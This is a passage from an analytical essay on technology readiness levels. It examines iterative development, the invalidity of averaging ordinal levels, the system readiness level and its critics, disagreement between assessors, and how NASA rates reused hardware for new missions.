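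### Products that developers keep revising

GAO has recently supplied more systematic evidence that development can loop back to earlier stages. *Leading Practices* (2022) draws on interviews with 13 leading companies, which used iterative design for hardware as well as software. *Leading Practices* (2023) describes the cycle for products that combine the two. A team models and simulates a design, checks with users, engineers and suppliers that it meets the right requirements, validates it, then produces and delivers it. The team adds data from each round to a shared digital record, which it uses to improve the next design. The aim is a minimum viable product, a first version that meets users' most essential needs. GAO compares the method to Agile, a way of writing software in short cycles with frequent feedback.

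The stages in such a cycle, including design, testing and work with users, often overlap, according to a GAO summary reposted in OrangeSlices AI's *Defense Acquisition Reform*. If the methane satellite from the earlier example had been in orbit for a year, one version of its image-processing software might be in daily use, at level 9, while engineers ran a second version on full-scale data on the ground, at level 6, and tried out pieces of a third in the laboratory, at level 4. A single level for "the software" would be wrong for at least two of the three versions, and all three ratings might change the next month.

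GAO has changed its benchmarks to match. *Leading Practices* (2024), a set of GAO slides, contrasts the "linear, incremental development" behind its traditional best practices with the "iterative, agile development" behind the new ones. But in December 2024 GAO found that the military departments' policies did not consistently reflect the newer approach, and the trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported that programmes differed in how they understood iterative development.

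GAO interviewed companies known for good results, so its interviews show that successful developers work in repeated cycles, but not how common this is elsewhere. Its current advice is to develop the product in such cycles but still add each critical technology only once it is mature. Iterative development and maturity levels conflict only when someone tries to assign a single level to the whole product while it is changing.

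### A record of evidence, or a required path

Defenders of the scale can accept most of these cases. They reply that a level records the evidence developers have gathered and does not prescribe the order in which they gather it. This reply has some support. Mankins allowed for technologies that skip levels 6 and 7, and the Pentagon lets assessors accept equivalent evidence.

The definition of a level also helps them. For a fixed design and a fixed use, the rating at time *t* is the highest level of any demonstration up to then:

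*R*(*t*) = max *d*(*s*), for all *s* ≤ *t*,

where *d*(*s*) is the level of a demonstration the technology passed at time *s*. A maximum of this kind can't go down. If a team flies a prototype and then spends two years back in the laboratory, its rating stays at 7, unless the design, the use or the operating environment changes. The rising order is a product of the bookkeeping, and the work itself may have zigzagged. The drawback is that a reader who sees only the 7 can't tell whether the team is preparing for production or has gone back to basic chemistry.

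Even if the critics are right, the scale can still be used to describe a technology's current status or to set a minimum, such as a rule that a technology must reach level 6 before full development begins. A team can meet that rule by any route, including one that skips the theory or repeats the laboratory stage.

The reply that the levels prescribe no path fails when a funder pays only for work within a band of levels, as many Horizon calls do, because the funder's rules then impose a path. Suppose a team uses a grant for levels 5 to 7 to test a new fuel cell. After 200 hours under realistic stress the membrane cracks, and nobody understands why. The team now needs research that belongs at level 1 or 2. Its grant may not cover that work, and a programme for early research may not accept a fuel cell that has already been through realistic tests. Some readiness scales for machine learning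 address this problem by including planned returns to earlier levels.

NASA's overlapping programmes, which Héder contrasts with Europe's strict cut-offs, let teams go back a short way but not all the way to basic science. Kline and Rosenberg's account of radical innovation suggests that teams may need to go back further. In their account, a team solves one problem only to find another, and its early commitments of money and people can keep it on the wrong path. They therefore recommend planning such projects around goals, rough schedules and budgets, and putting off large commitments until the team has learned more.

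## Whether the numbers can be added, averaged or compared

To apply a rule such as "at least level 6", assessors only have to know which of two levels is higher. Managers often also subtract one level from another to see how far a technology still has to go, or average the levels of a system's parts to get one figure for the whole. Both calculations assume that the levels are equally spaced. The definitions don't support this assumption, since joining a few parts on a laboratory bench and flying a finished system on a real mission can each move a technology up by one level.

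### Ordinal and cardinal scales

The usual test of which calculations a scale allows comes from psychology. In the 1930s a British scientific committee debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that its members disagreed about what "measurement" meant. He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and then sorted scales by how much the numerals can be changed without losing the information they carry.

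| Type of scale | Example | Changes that leave the scale intact |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Footballers' shirt numbers | Any exchange of numbers |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant, or both |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant |

Readiness levels form an ordinal scale. El-Khoury and Kenley point out that letters of the alphabet could replace the nine numbers with no loss of information. On cardinal scales, which include interval and ratio scales, the distances between numbers also have meaning. The gap between 10°C and 20°C equals the gap between 20°C and 30°C, and the two gaps are still equal in Fahrenheit.

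Stevens judged a statistic by whether its result holds under every change of numbers the scale allows. On an ordinal scale, the median passes this test and the mean does not. If three components are at levels 3, 7 and 9, the one at level 7 stays in the middle whatever numbers replace the levels, as long as the order stays the same.

Suppose that system A has components at levels 3 and 9, and system B has two components at level 7. A averages 6 and B averages 7, so B looks more mature. Now replace each level *k* with a value that Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, derived from experts' judgements:

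value = 0.346 + 0.012 × *k*³.

Level 3 becomes 0.67, level 7 becomes 4.46 and level 9 becomes 9.09. A now averages about 4.88 and B about 4.46, so A looks more mature, even though nobody has tested anything or changed any component's rank.

The example works even if Conrow's values are wrong. They keep the levels in order, which is all an ordinal scale requires, and there is no more reason to treat the numbers 1 to 9 as the true values. The question of which system has the higher average maturity therefore has no answer until someone specifies the distances between levels. Subtraction has the same problem. Going from level 3 to 5 and from 7 to 9 are both "two levels", but with Conrow's values the first is a gain of 1.18 and the second 4.63.

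Some comparisons of averages hold whatever numbers are assigned to the levels, as long as the numbers keep the levels in order. If two systems' components are each ranked from lowest to highest and matched in pairs, and one system is at least as high in every pair and higher in at least one, that system has the higher average. For example, a system with components at levels 6 and 8 has a higher average than one with components at 5 and 8. A and B don't meet this condition because A has both the lowest component and the highest.

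Psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data, and Stevens allowed this on pragmatic grounds because it often led to fruitful results. He warned, however, that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. El-Khoury and Kenley likewise accept that arithmetic on levels may do little harm over a small part of the scale, provided that users test it. Components at levels 6 and 8 have the same raw average as two components at 7, and with Conrow's values the averages differ by only 0.25. Components at 3 and 9 have the same raw average as two at 6, but with Conrow's values the averages differ by 1.94.

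### Averages weighted by cost

The simplest way to get one figure for a system is to weight each component's level by its share of the system's cost:

weighted level = (*c*₁*T*₁ + *c*₂*T*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*T*ₙ) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ),

where *T* is a component's level and *c* is its cost. Fahimian and Behdinan (2017), in *On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design*, describe how two researchers, Lee and Thomas, calculated this average for 28 NASA space programmes, and others have used versions of it to look for links between readiness and delay.

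El-Khoury and Kenley object to the cost-weighted average for three reasons. The levels are ordinal, so their mean is undefined. Even if they were cardinal, cost would be a poor weight, because an expensive component is not necessarily a critical one. Even with better weights, an average might be the wrong way to combine components that all have to work.

The methane satellite from the earlier example shows the problem with weighting levels by cost. Its sensor is at level 5, its cooler at 8 and its software at 6. If they account for 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the cost, the weighted level is 6.4. If the cooler's supplier then doubles the price, the weighted level rises to about 6.8 because the most mature part now has a larger share of the cost, even though the satellite is no closer to flying.

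Fahimian and Behdinan link arithmetic on raw levels to large losses. Their example is a solar array for the BS 702 spacecraft, which was at level 6 at launch. Calculations from the raw levels implied no cost growth or delay, but arrays of this design later lost power in orbit, and the owners of six spacecraft filed insurance claims totalling $1.04 billion. The example is weak evidence against such arithmetic, because a single array has only one level, which leaves nothing to average, and better-spaced numbers would not have revealed the fault.

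In 2002 Mankins proposed an integrated technology index for comparing the technological challenge of competing designs. It multiplies three figures for each new technology in a design and averages the results:

index = sum of (Δ*T* × *D* × *V*) / *N*.

Δ*T* is the number of levels the technology still has to advance, *D* is a rating of how hard the remaining research and development will be, *V* is a rating of how much the design depends on the technology, and *N* is the number of technologies. A higher index means a harder development project.

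El-Khoury and Kenley point out that the index breaks the ordinal rule twice, first by subtracting levels and then by averaging the products. A technology going from level 3 to 5 adds as much to the index as one going from 7 to 9 if their other ratings are equal. Assessors could correct for this by giving the second technology a higher difficulty rating. But they would then have to decide how much of the difficulty the number of levels already covers, and they could easily disagree.

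### A score for the whole system

These averages leave out the connections between components, where many projects go wrong. A technology manager at BP told Olechowski and colleagues that many of the big mistakes he had seen in 18 years came from poorly managed interfaces. In 2006 Brian Sauser and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a *system readiness level* that would account for these connections.

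The method starts with an *integration readiness level*, a rating from 1 to 9 for the interface between two components. *Using a System Maturity Scale to Monitor and Evaluate the Development* (Magnaye, Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez, 2009) lists the definitions. At level 1, engineers have chosen the medium that will join the components. At level 3, the components can exchange data that both can interpret, and at level 5, at least one of them can start, manage and end the exchange. At level 7, tests have shown that the connection meets its requirements, and at level 9, it has worked on real missions. Magnaye and colleagues say many failed integrations never get past level 3, because people assume two technologies are fully integrated once they can exchange information.

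These definitions suit data links better than pipes or bolted joints. In the conference talk *The TRA Tool*, Popovich (2025), a spacecraft engineer at Northrop Grumman, says that the first versions followed a standard model of computer networks and that later ones adopted the technology scale's laboratory, relevant and operational environments. He still asks whether one number can describe an interface that involves several engineering fields.

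The system score combines the two sets of ratings. Let *T*ⱼ be the readiness level of component *j*, and *I*ᵢⱼ the integration level between components *i* and *j*. A component has an integration level of 9 with itself, and two components with no connection have a level of 0. Each component gets a score

*S*ᵢ = (1/*n*ᵢ) × sum over *j* of (*I*ᵢⱼ/9) × (*T*ⱼ/9),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of connections component *i* has, including the one with itself. The system readiness level is the average of these scores, so it falls between 0 and 1.

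For two components at levels *a* and *b*, joined by an interface at level *r*, the formula reduces to

*S* = (*a* + *b*)(9 + *r*)/324.

The component levels affect the result only through their sum. With an interface at level 5, components at levels 9 and 3 score about 0.52, and so do two components at level 6, although the first system combines a proven product with a laboratory experiment and the second has two working prototypes. The total can also hide an immature interface. Two components at level 9 joined by an interface at level 1 score 0.56, exactly the same as two components and an interface all at level 6, even though engineers have barely begun to connect the parts of the first system.

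Magnaye and colleagues match ranges of the score to phases of a weapons programme: 0.40 to 0.59 is technology development, 0.60 to 0.79 is engineering development, and 0.80 to 0.89 is production. They call the ranges notional and say each programme should set its own. The ranges had already varied within a single set of slides from 2008, Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez's *System Maturity Indices for Decision Support in the Defense Acquisition Process*, which places a score of 0.78 in system development on one slide and in operations and support, two phases later, on a subsequent slide.

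### Kujawski's critique and Sauser's defence

Edouard Kujawski, a systems engineer who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, has been the score's most persistent critic. In *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013), he calls the matrix calculations "meaningless" because both sets of ratings are ordinal. He adds that several major defence programmes had adopted the score without adequately scrutinising its realism or mathematics, and that using it could harm a system's development.

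Three years earlier, Kujawski had presented counterexamples in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* (2010). One starts from a system that Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez had used to teach the method, with components at levels 9, 6 and 6. An interface at level 1 joins the first two components, an interface at level 7 joins the second and third, and the system scores 0.52. When Kujawski added an interface at level 9 between the first and third components, the system's score rose to 0.58. The link to a proven component also made the unproven third component look more mature, raising its own score from 0.59 to 0.73, which is higher than its readiness level alone would give it (6/9, or 0.67).

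The system's score still rises, to 0.54, if the new link is at level 7, like the one already joining the two level 6 components. The third component then scores 0.65, below its own 0.67. Engineers have added a connection that still needs work, yet the system appears closer to completion. Sauser's group could answer that its definitions rule out the previous case, because an interface can reach level 9 only if the components it joins are at level 9 too, but a level 7 link is more plausible.

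In slides that share the 2009 paper's title, Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and Magnaye acknowledge that a less mature system can receive a higher score than a more mature one, because the ratings are ordinal and multiplication "is not a valid operation" on ordinal numbers. They defend the method by comparing it to other useful scores calculated from ranks, such as a student's grade point average. But they say managers should compare a system's score only with earlier or later scores of the same system, just as nobody should compare a physics student's average with a biology student's. The 2009 paper also allows comparisons with a very similar system.

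Kujawski replies that a grade average lets good marks make up for bad ones, which a manager should not allow when one critical technology is failing. Universities also don't multiply one grade by another. He sees no relation between the effort of taking a sensor from level 5 to level 7 and that of doing the same for a power system, so technologies are not interchangeable in the way that academic subjects roughly are.

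The restriction to a single system is a better defence than the comparison with grades. If some components or interfaces advance, none falls back and the design stays the same, then the score rises whatever positive numbers are assigned to the levels, provided they keep the order. A manager can therefore trust the direction of the change, but not its size. The manager can't use the score to choose which component to advance, because the answer depends on how the levels are spaced.

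Sauser's group proposed using the score for that choice as well. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez applied it to a robotic mission to service the Hubble Space Telescope, with six technologies and an initial score of 0.48. They used an optimisation model to find the cheapest way to reach a higher target each year. In the plan for year 4, the system scores 0.896, at the very top of the production range, but the interface between the technology for approaching the telescope and the technology for grappling it is only at level 5. The robot would need that interface to take hold of the telescope. Raising the score elsewhere was cheaper, and because the rest of the system scored highly, the overall score did not reveal the interface's low level.

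Sauser also appealed to experience, writing in a 2010 email, which Kujawski reproduced, that the score "has been working well with all of our customers and stakeholders". He offered to put Kujawski in touch with them, but Kujawski says that he never sent the contact details. Satisfied users would show that the score is convenient, and perhaps that preparing it makes engineers look at their interfaces, but not that it ranks anything correctly. Magnaye and colleagues themselves wrote in 2009 that the method still had to be proven on enough real systems.

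One team outside the group, at the farm machinery company John Deere, tried the score and gave up. Its engineers told Olechowski and colleagues that the matrix multiplication "fell apart right away". A NASA technologist said that everybody wants a system-level measure but nobody has come up with a useful one. Two accounts are too few to show how often the score fails, but both came from organisations that wanted a score that worked.

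### Putting integration inside the levels

Jimenez and Mavris (2014), in *Characterization of Technology Integration Based on Technology Readiness Levels*, object to rating integration separately because they consider it already part of technology readiness. The definitions support them, since a technology can't reach even level 4 until its basic pieces work together. If assessors also rate integration on a second scale and multiply the two ratings, they count some of the same evidence twice.

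According to Olechowski and colleagues, Jimenez and Mavris have three objections to the system readiness level. They doubt that the integration scale applies to all kinds of technology, reject the assumption that technology and integration ratings are independent, and object to averaging them. Correcting the arithmetic would not resolve the second objection. If a component can't reach level 9 until its connections do, the two ratings tend to rise together, so high scores on both are not separate pieces of evidence.

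One proposal, illustrated with an emerging aeronautical technology, adds a description of integration to each of the nine levels. Assessors would then know which connections a technology should have demonstrated at its current level and which it needs for the next. This requires no new arithmetic, but a component may have several neighbours and work well with only some of them. One level would have to represent all those connections, so assessors would still need to record the bad ones individually.

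### The lowest component

By convention, a system takes the rating of its lowest-rated component, which avoids averaging. Olechowski and colleagues call this the weakest-link method. In a large system, each subsystem takes the rating of its lowest component, and the whole system takes the rating of its lowest subsystem.

Rating a system by its lowest component is valid on an ordinal scale, since that component stays the lowest under any renumbering that keeps the order. It also makes engineering sense, because proven parts can't compensate for an unproven one if the system depends on all its critical technologies. A director at Raytheon said the method quickly draws attention to low levels and pushes the programme manager to put resources into them.

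The drawback is that the rule discards a lot of information. A BP blowout preventer, the assembly of valves that seals an oil well in an emergency, needed new outlet valves. Nobody had tested the new valves under the sea, so they were at level 3, and the rule put the whole assembly at level 3. An engineering manager said that "management gets a minor stroke" at such a result. Yet the team could have moved the valves to level 5 quickly and with little effort by testing them in a hyperbaric chamber, which reproduces the pressure of deep water. The assembly's rating would have been the same if every part had been at level 3, or if the valves had needed ten years of research.

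The result also depends on how many components the assessors list. Adding a component can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a thorough team may report a lower level than a careless one for the same system. NASA's handbook implies that when engineers replace one small part of a vehicle at level 9, the whole vehicle drops to the new part's level, but NASA staff told Olechowski and colleagues that they were still considering the question.

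Taking the lowest level is also too strict when the design includes a backup. If the methane satellite could fly with either of two sensors, one at level 5 and the other at level 7, the manager should count the better one. The right rule would be to take the highest level among alternatives and the lowest among parts that the system cannot do without. Both steps are valid on an ordinal scale. El-Khoury and Kenley similarly suggest using the work breakdown structure, a chart of a project's parts and tasks, to find parallel branches and critical paths. They also recommend replacing averages with the system readiness level, although they had criticised it a few pages earlier as a weighted sum of levels.

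For managers who need more than a single minimum, Kujawski suggests a table of how many components and interfaces are at each level, or a pair of numbers giving the lowest level of each. In the three-component system that scored 0.52, the lowest component level is 6 and the lowest interface level is 1, so managers can see that engineers have hardly started on an interface. For a project with more than 500 components, BP used a bar chart of how many were at each level, divided into low, medium and high difficulty. Kujawski concedes that such displays have limited use, because they don't estimate the cost, delay or risk of the remaining work. He thinks programmes need a quantitative risk analysis for that.

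People still want a single number despite these arguments. Popovich says that both the lowest level and the average oversimplify a complex problem, but his software calculates both, along with the system readiness level and the scores of individual components. It also lists the technologies at the lowest level, so a user can at least see which ones caused the low figure.

### Putting distances on the scale

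Conrow tried to justify doing arithmetic with the levels by estimating the distances between them. He asked experts to compare the maturity of the nine levels two at a time, for all 36 pairs. He then combined their answers with the analytic hierarchy process, which turns pairwise comparisons into a single set of values.

If the experts judge level 9 to be three times as mature as level 6, and level 6 twice as mature as level 4, they should also judge level 9 to be six times as mature as level 4. Real answers are seldom this consistent. The method puts all the ratios in a square matrix and finds the values that fit them well overall (the matrix's principal eigenvector). Conrow scaled the results so that level 9 had a value of 9, then fitted a curve to them. The table gives the values on that curve, which is why level 9 comes out at slightly more than 9.

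| Level | Calibrated value | Gain over the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | – |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 1.09 |
| 7 | 4.46 | 1.52 |
| 8 | 6.49 | 2.03 |
| 9 | 9.09 | 2.60 |

By this measure, the last step is about thirty times as large as the first. The raw numbers differ from the calibrated ones by an average of 166 per cent, and most of the difference is at the low levels. At levels 2 and 3 the raw number is about four and a half times the calibrated value, while at level 8 it is less than 25 per cent larger. The curve accounts for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the experts' values, and analysts can use it to assign values between levels. The close fit shows that the experts' values rise smoothly, but it isn't evidence that they are correct.

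El-Khoury and Kenley doubt that the experts had a clear question to answer. They ask what it would mean to say that level 9 is 2.5 times as mature as level 6. Maturity has several dimensions, such as the risk of delay and the risk of cost growth, and a technology can be ahead on one and behind on another. They would ask experts about one dimension at a time, for instance how the odds of meeting the schedule at level 9 compare with those at level 6. They accept that Conrow's calibration captures the general idea that the differences between levels get larger towards the top.

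Conrow's method has a respectable precedent in a loudness scale that Stevens helped to create by asking listeners to judge the ratios between pairs of tones. Stevens defended the scale and classed it as a ratio scale. But his listeners heard both tones and judged a single property, whereas Conrow's experts compared two written definitions by a standard that each expert may have understood differently.

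Fahimian and Behdinan replaced experts' judgements with ratios of development times. They used NASA records to find how long each of seven aeronautical technologies had taken from the start of its development to reach each level up to 6, then ran the same method separately for each technology. Because time is measurable, their results have a clear meaning that Conrow's lack.

The times taken to reach each level also vary a great deal between technologies, which undermines the use of one curve for all of them. A fibre seal for engines took 3.5 years to reach level 3 and 12.5 years to reach level 6, including one year that Fahimian and Behdinan assumed for level 1. For a thermal barrier the figures were 1.8 and 2.9 years. Calibrating the levels by time makes their averages meaningful, but the ranking of two systems can depend on which technology's times are used. Suppose one system has components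 at levels 3 and 6, and another has two at level 5. The first has the higher average with the seal's times, but the second does with the thermal barrier's.

The hierarchy process also adds nothing when the ratios come from actual times, because the values it produces are just those times divided by their total. Each technology's values therefore add up to 1, so analysts can compare two technologies' patterns of progress but not their individual values. Fahimian and Behdinan nevertheless say that comparisons across technologies are meaningful.

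The second problem is the assumption that level 1 takes one year. Fahimian and Behdinan checked it by testing whether the ratios were consistent with one another, but ratios of times are consistent whatever duration is assumed. The assumption matters most for a technology called Direct To, which took only 1.6 years to go from level 1 to level 6. Its level 6 is worth 2.6 times its level 1 if level 1 takes a year, but 17 times if level 1 takes a tenth of a year.

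Cumulative times are also easy to misread. For the thermal barrier, level 6 has twice the value of level 2, and Fahimian and Behdinan conclude that the step from 5 to 6 took twice as long as the step from 1 to 2. In their data, the step from 5 to 6 took 0.2 years and the step from 1 to 2 took 0.4 years.

Analysts can relate levels to an outcome such as delay without choosing distances between levels. A linear regression on the raw numbers forces the expected delay to change by the same amount at every step. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest treating the levels as separate categories instead, so that the regression estimates each level's delay from the data and the gaps can be any size. This takes more data because the regression must estimate nine numbers, rather than the two needed for a straight line. A sample as small as the 28 NASA programmes would supply only about three programmes per level.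 With so few, an analyst could merge the levels into two groups, such as below 6 and 6 or above, which still relies only on the order of the levels.

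## Whether a level means the same thing to different assessors, in different settings and over time

Treating the levels as categories avoids the arithmetic but still assumes that all the technologies in one category have passed comparable tests. Two sensors might both be at level 6 only because one had a lenient assessor, or because one rating is ten years old. Disagreement between assessors is a problem of *reliability*, the degree to which different people, or one person on two occasions, give the same technology the same level. Even assessors who agree may have to give a technology a lower level for one job than for another. A level can also go out of date without any change to the design.

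### What users of the scale complain about

Much of the evidence on how people use the scale comes from a study by Olechowski and colleagues. They interviewed 19 people at organisations chosen to cover a range of industries: NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. Some had used readiness levels for more than eight years and others for less than two. The researchers also collected the organisations' written guidelines, and sorted every complaint about the scale into 15 problems. Seven concern the complexity of systems, such as immature interfaces. Six concern planning and review, such as the lack of a standard way to plan for failure. The last two, the subjectivity of assessors and the imprecision of the scale, concern whether the ratings can be trusted.

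Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, asked a larger group to rank the 15 problems. They invited about 5,370 members of the International Council on Systems Engineering and also advertised the survey online. Of the 167 people who gave usable answers, 113 completed the ranking. Each saw 15 sets of five problems and picked the most and least critical in each set. A problem's score is the number of "most critical" picks it received minus the number of "least critical" picks, divided by 113. Since each problem appeared in five sets, the score can range from −5 to 5.

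| Rank | Problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integration of components | 1.83 |
| 2 | Maturity of interfaces | 1.47 |
| 3 | A changed component or environment | 1.30 |
| 6 | Imprecision of the scale | 0.35 |
| 9 | Subjectivity of the assessment | 0.15 |
| 11 | Waivers | −0.81 |
| 15 | Visual display of the levels | −2.67 |

Subjectivity came ninth, but users were divided on it, picking it as the most critical problem 123 times and as the least critical 106 times. Tomaschek and colleagues say the scores in the middle of the table are too close, and the opinions behind them too varied, to support a ranking. Fewer than 4 per cent of the people invited replied, and 61 per cent of the responses came from aerospace or defence, where handbooks and trained assessors are most common. A survey of opinions also can't detect disagreements that nobody has noticed. When a team agrees on one level in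 a meeting, its members don't find out what each would have written down separately.

### Why assessors disagree

The definitions depend on words such as "demonstration", "validation" and "proven". A risk manager at Bombardier, the Canadian aircraft maker, told Olechowski and colleagues about reviews in which everyone had read the definition, but one person wanted a physical test and another would accept a simulation. Assessors also have to decide what to do when a technology passes some tests and fails others, and whether a test should reproduce ordinary operation or the worst case. Alstom's divisions use at least three versions of the scale, perhaps because each wanted wording that suited its own products.

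Some of the words also mean different things in different branches of engineering. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its systems engineering handbook, gives the example of "breadboard", which had a precise meaning in electrical engineering before other engineers borrowed it. NASA tells assessors to agree on their terms first, but accepts that they will still have to make judgement calls, such as whether a test unit is close enough to the final design to count as a prototype.

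The middle of the scale confuses people most. Bakke and Haskins (2018), in *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox*, asked people who mostly worked in product development to match 18 statements typical of the definitions to levels without looking them up. They did best on levels 1 and 9, with 57 per cent of answers correct. Their answers were more scattered above level 4, and they were most likely to misread statements about levels 5, 6 and 7. Most of them knew little about the scale, so the survey tests how clear the wording is to newcomers, not how accurately trained assessors apply it. But the Pentagon and GAO use levels 6 and 7 as thresholds, so confusion there can affect expensive decisions.

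Assessors' interests can also affect the level they assign. The person who best understands a complex technology is often its developer, who sometimes has to assess it. Olechowski and colleagues list several reasons why a developer might rate the technology highly, including competition for resources and a wish to avoid scrutiny. An engineering manager at John Deere said that whoever favours a technology will "inevitably" rate it higher than everybody else. Applicants for EU grants have a similar reason to overstate or understate their level, depending on what the grant requires.

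The bias can also run the other way. Beauchamp and Frerking (2023), in *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA’s Best Practices Guide*, describe the problems that led NASA to rewrite its guidance. Both work at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds many of NASA's planetary spacecraft. They say technologists overestimated readiness, while flight project managers were too averse to risk. Ratings also varied between NASA centres and between proposal review boards.

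People can disagree in this way without being dishonest. Bakke and Haskins describe a 2009 survey in which Robinson and colleagues showed the same data to technology developers and programme managers. The ratings differed by three levels, partly because the two groups had different ideas of a relevant environment. Developers tended to think tests in real conditions cost too much, and managers thought simulations were too poor a substitute.

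Waivers cause a different kind of confusion because they change the consequences of a level but not the level itself. When a technology misses the minimum level for a decision gate, managers can cancel the project, delay it, or accept the risk and go ahead. At BP, a team that wants to go ahead must write a report and get 15 people to sign it, including engineers, independent verifiers and vice-presidents. Under the Pentagon's 2011 guidance, the official in charge of the milestone decided after considering the programme manager's plan for reducing the risk. Olechowski and colleagues found no formal procedure at the other six organisations, although technologies often missed the required level.

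A project that passed a level 6 gate may therefore have had technologies below level 6. A demanding waiver process might also encourage inflated ratings, since a team may find it easier to persuade an assessor that a 5 is a 6 than to collect 15 signatures. This is an inference from the incentives, and the interviewees reported no examples of it.

### An attempt to measure agreement

Malcolm Townes, who studies how universities pass technology to companies, says there is no indication that anyone has shown NASA's scale to be valid and reliable. He tries to produce a clearer scale and test it in *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* (2023, revised November 2025). His version adds a level 0 for ideas that nobody has yet worked out, rewrites the definitions, and gives examples for drugs, medical devices and other technologies. Two people who had run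 university technology transfer offices checked the definitions, and both judged eight of the ten fully useful.

Townes then wrote one- or two-page summaries of ten technologies in the style universities use to advertise their inventions. He altered some of them so that the set would cover a range of levels. He invited 22 people with experience of judging technologies to rate all ten, and then again at least two weeks later without looking at their first answers. Few took part. The paper's text gives the number as four, but its tables list five raters in the first round, one of whom rated only four technologies, and four who rated all ten twice.

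Townes measured agreement with the intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between the technologies rather than from the raters or chance. It is 1 if the raters agree perfectly and about 0 if their ratings have nothing in common. Krippendorff's alpha works on a similar scale, and Townes cites 0.667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions.

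| Comparison | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters, first round | 0 or below | −0.05 |
| Different raters, second round | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Same raters, first and second rounds | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Townes published the individual ratings. In the first round, the highest and lowest differed by at least four levels for eight of the ten technologies. If a funder had required level 6, the raters would have disagreed about the eligibility of all ten technologies in the first round and seven in the second. Some raters were also more consistent between rounds than others. One never changed a rating by more than one level, while another changed three ratings by five levels each.

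Townes had too few raters to establish how reliable his scale is, as he acknowledges. For the second round, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the intraclass correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.61, so agreement could be anywhere from none to moderate. His raters also worked alone from short summaries. A formal assessment team reads test records, asks for missing ones and discusses its conclusions, so it would probably rate more consistently.

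Townes nevertheless concludes that his results support the hypothesis that a rewritten scale can reduce variation between assessors. They can't support it, because nobody rated the same ten technologies on NASA's original scale. He also suggests merging his ten levels into five, which he expects to improve agreement. It probably would, since raters would have fewer levels to choose from. But the merger would combine 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, leaving the boundary between 5 and 6 in place. Raters who made the same judgements would therefore still have disagreed about the same technologies at a level 6 gate.

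NASA has tried to make assessments more consistent by specifying the required evidence more closely. It surveyed its centres in 2012 and 2013 and published a best practices guide in 2020, partly in response to GAO's criticism that its assessments were too subjective. Under the guide, the developer and the customer first agree on what the technology must do and in what environment. The assessors then work through a list of questions, ten for level 3, and the technology passes only if every answer is positive and backed by objective evidence. JPL has trained its staff in the method.

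Faidi and Olechowski (2020), in *Identifying Gaps in Automating the Assessment of Technology Readiness Levels*, suggest that automating the assessment could reduce human bias. Software would apply the same rules every time, but someone would still have to decide which environment is relevant and which test records to give the software, and assessors already disagree about both.

### Reusing proven hardware

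Even perfectly consistent assessors would have to give some technologies more than one level. One example is the system that guided NASA's Perseverance rover to its landing site on Mars in 2021. The system works out where the spacecraft is by comparing pictures taken during the descent with a map made from orbit. Beauchamp and Frerking trace its progress from a concept study in 1989 (level 1) through tests on a helicopter and a small rocket in 2015 (levels 6 and 7) to the landing (level 9).

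Suppose another team wants to use an identical unit to land near the south pole of the Moon. Following the flowchart in NASA's handbook, the assessor first asks whether an identical unit has already operated in an identical configuration and environment. It hasn't, so the unit can't keep its level 9. Under NASA's rule for such "heritage" systems, the rating drops to 5, at least at first. The assessor then examines how much of the evidence from Mars still applies.

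| What the Mars mission showed | Whether it applies to the Moon |
|---|---|
| The computer processes pictures fast enough | Yes, if the new descent needs no faster processing |
| The software recognises landmarks | Only partly, because the Sun stays low near the pole and casts long, shifting shadows |
| The hardware survives launch and space travel | Probably, after checks on temperature and radiation |
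| The system works during a descent that begins under a parachute | No, because the Moon has no air to fill a parachute |

If further analysis showed that the new conditions were close enough to the old ones, the assessors could raise the rating to 6 or 7, though here they would probably want tests with realistic polar shadows first. Until then, the unchanged unit would be at level 9 for Mars and level 5 for the Moon.

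A level therefore applies to a technology in a particular use, as with the methane sensor that would need a new rating for Jupiter. The use includes the configuration, the environment, the required performance and the required lifetime. Two years of operation on one mission do not prove that a pump can run for fifteen on another, even in the same orbit. For this reason, developers following NASA's guide are expected to identify by level 4 the parts that limit a technology's life, and to finish life tests by level 8.

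The use that a level refers to also becomes more specific as a technology matures. According to Beauchamp and Frerking, low levels refer to a general class of missions, middle levels to a reference mission, and levels 6 to 9 to the requirements of a specific mission. A technology can therefore lose a level when it is chosen for a real mission that is harsher than the reference mission. The US Federal Highway Administration similarly asks its panels assessing road technology how closely the test environment resembles the one in which people will use the technology.

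The rule for heritage systems would put the landing system at level 5, alongside new technologies that are usually only partly finished assemblies. The landing system would probably need much less work than these, because it is a complete product that has worked on another planet. NASA seems to accept this discrepancy because it worries more about projects treating adapted hardware as finished. Its handbook warns that such projects often skimp on important steps in development.

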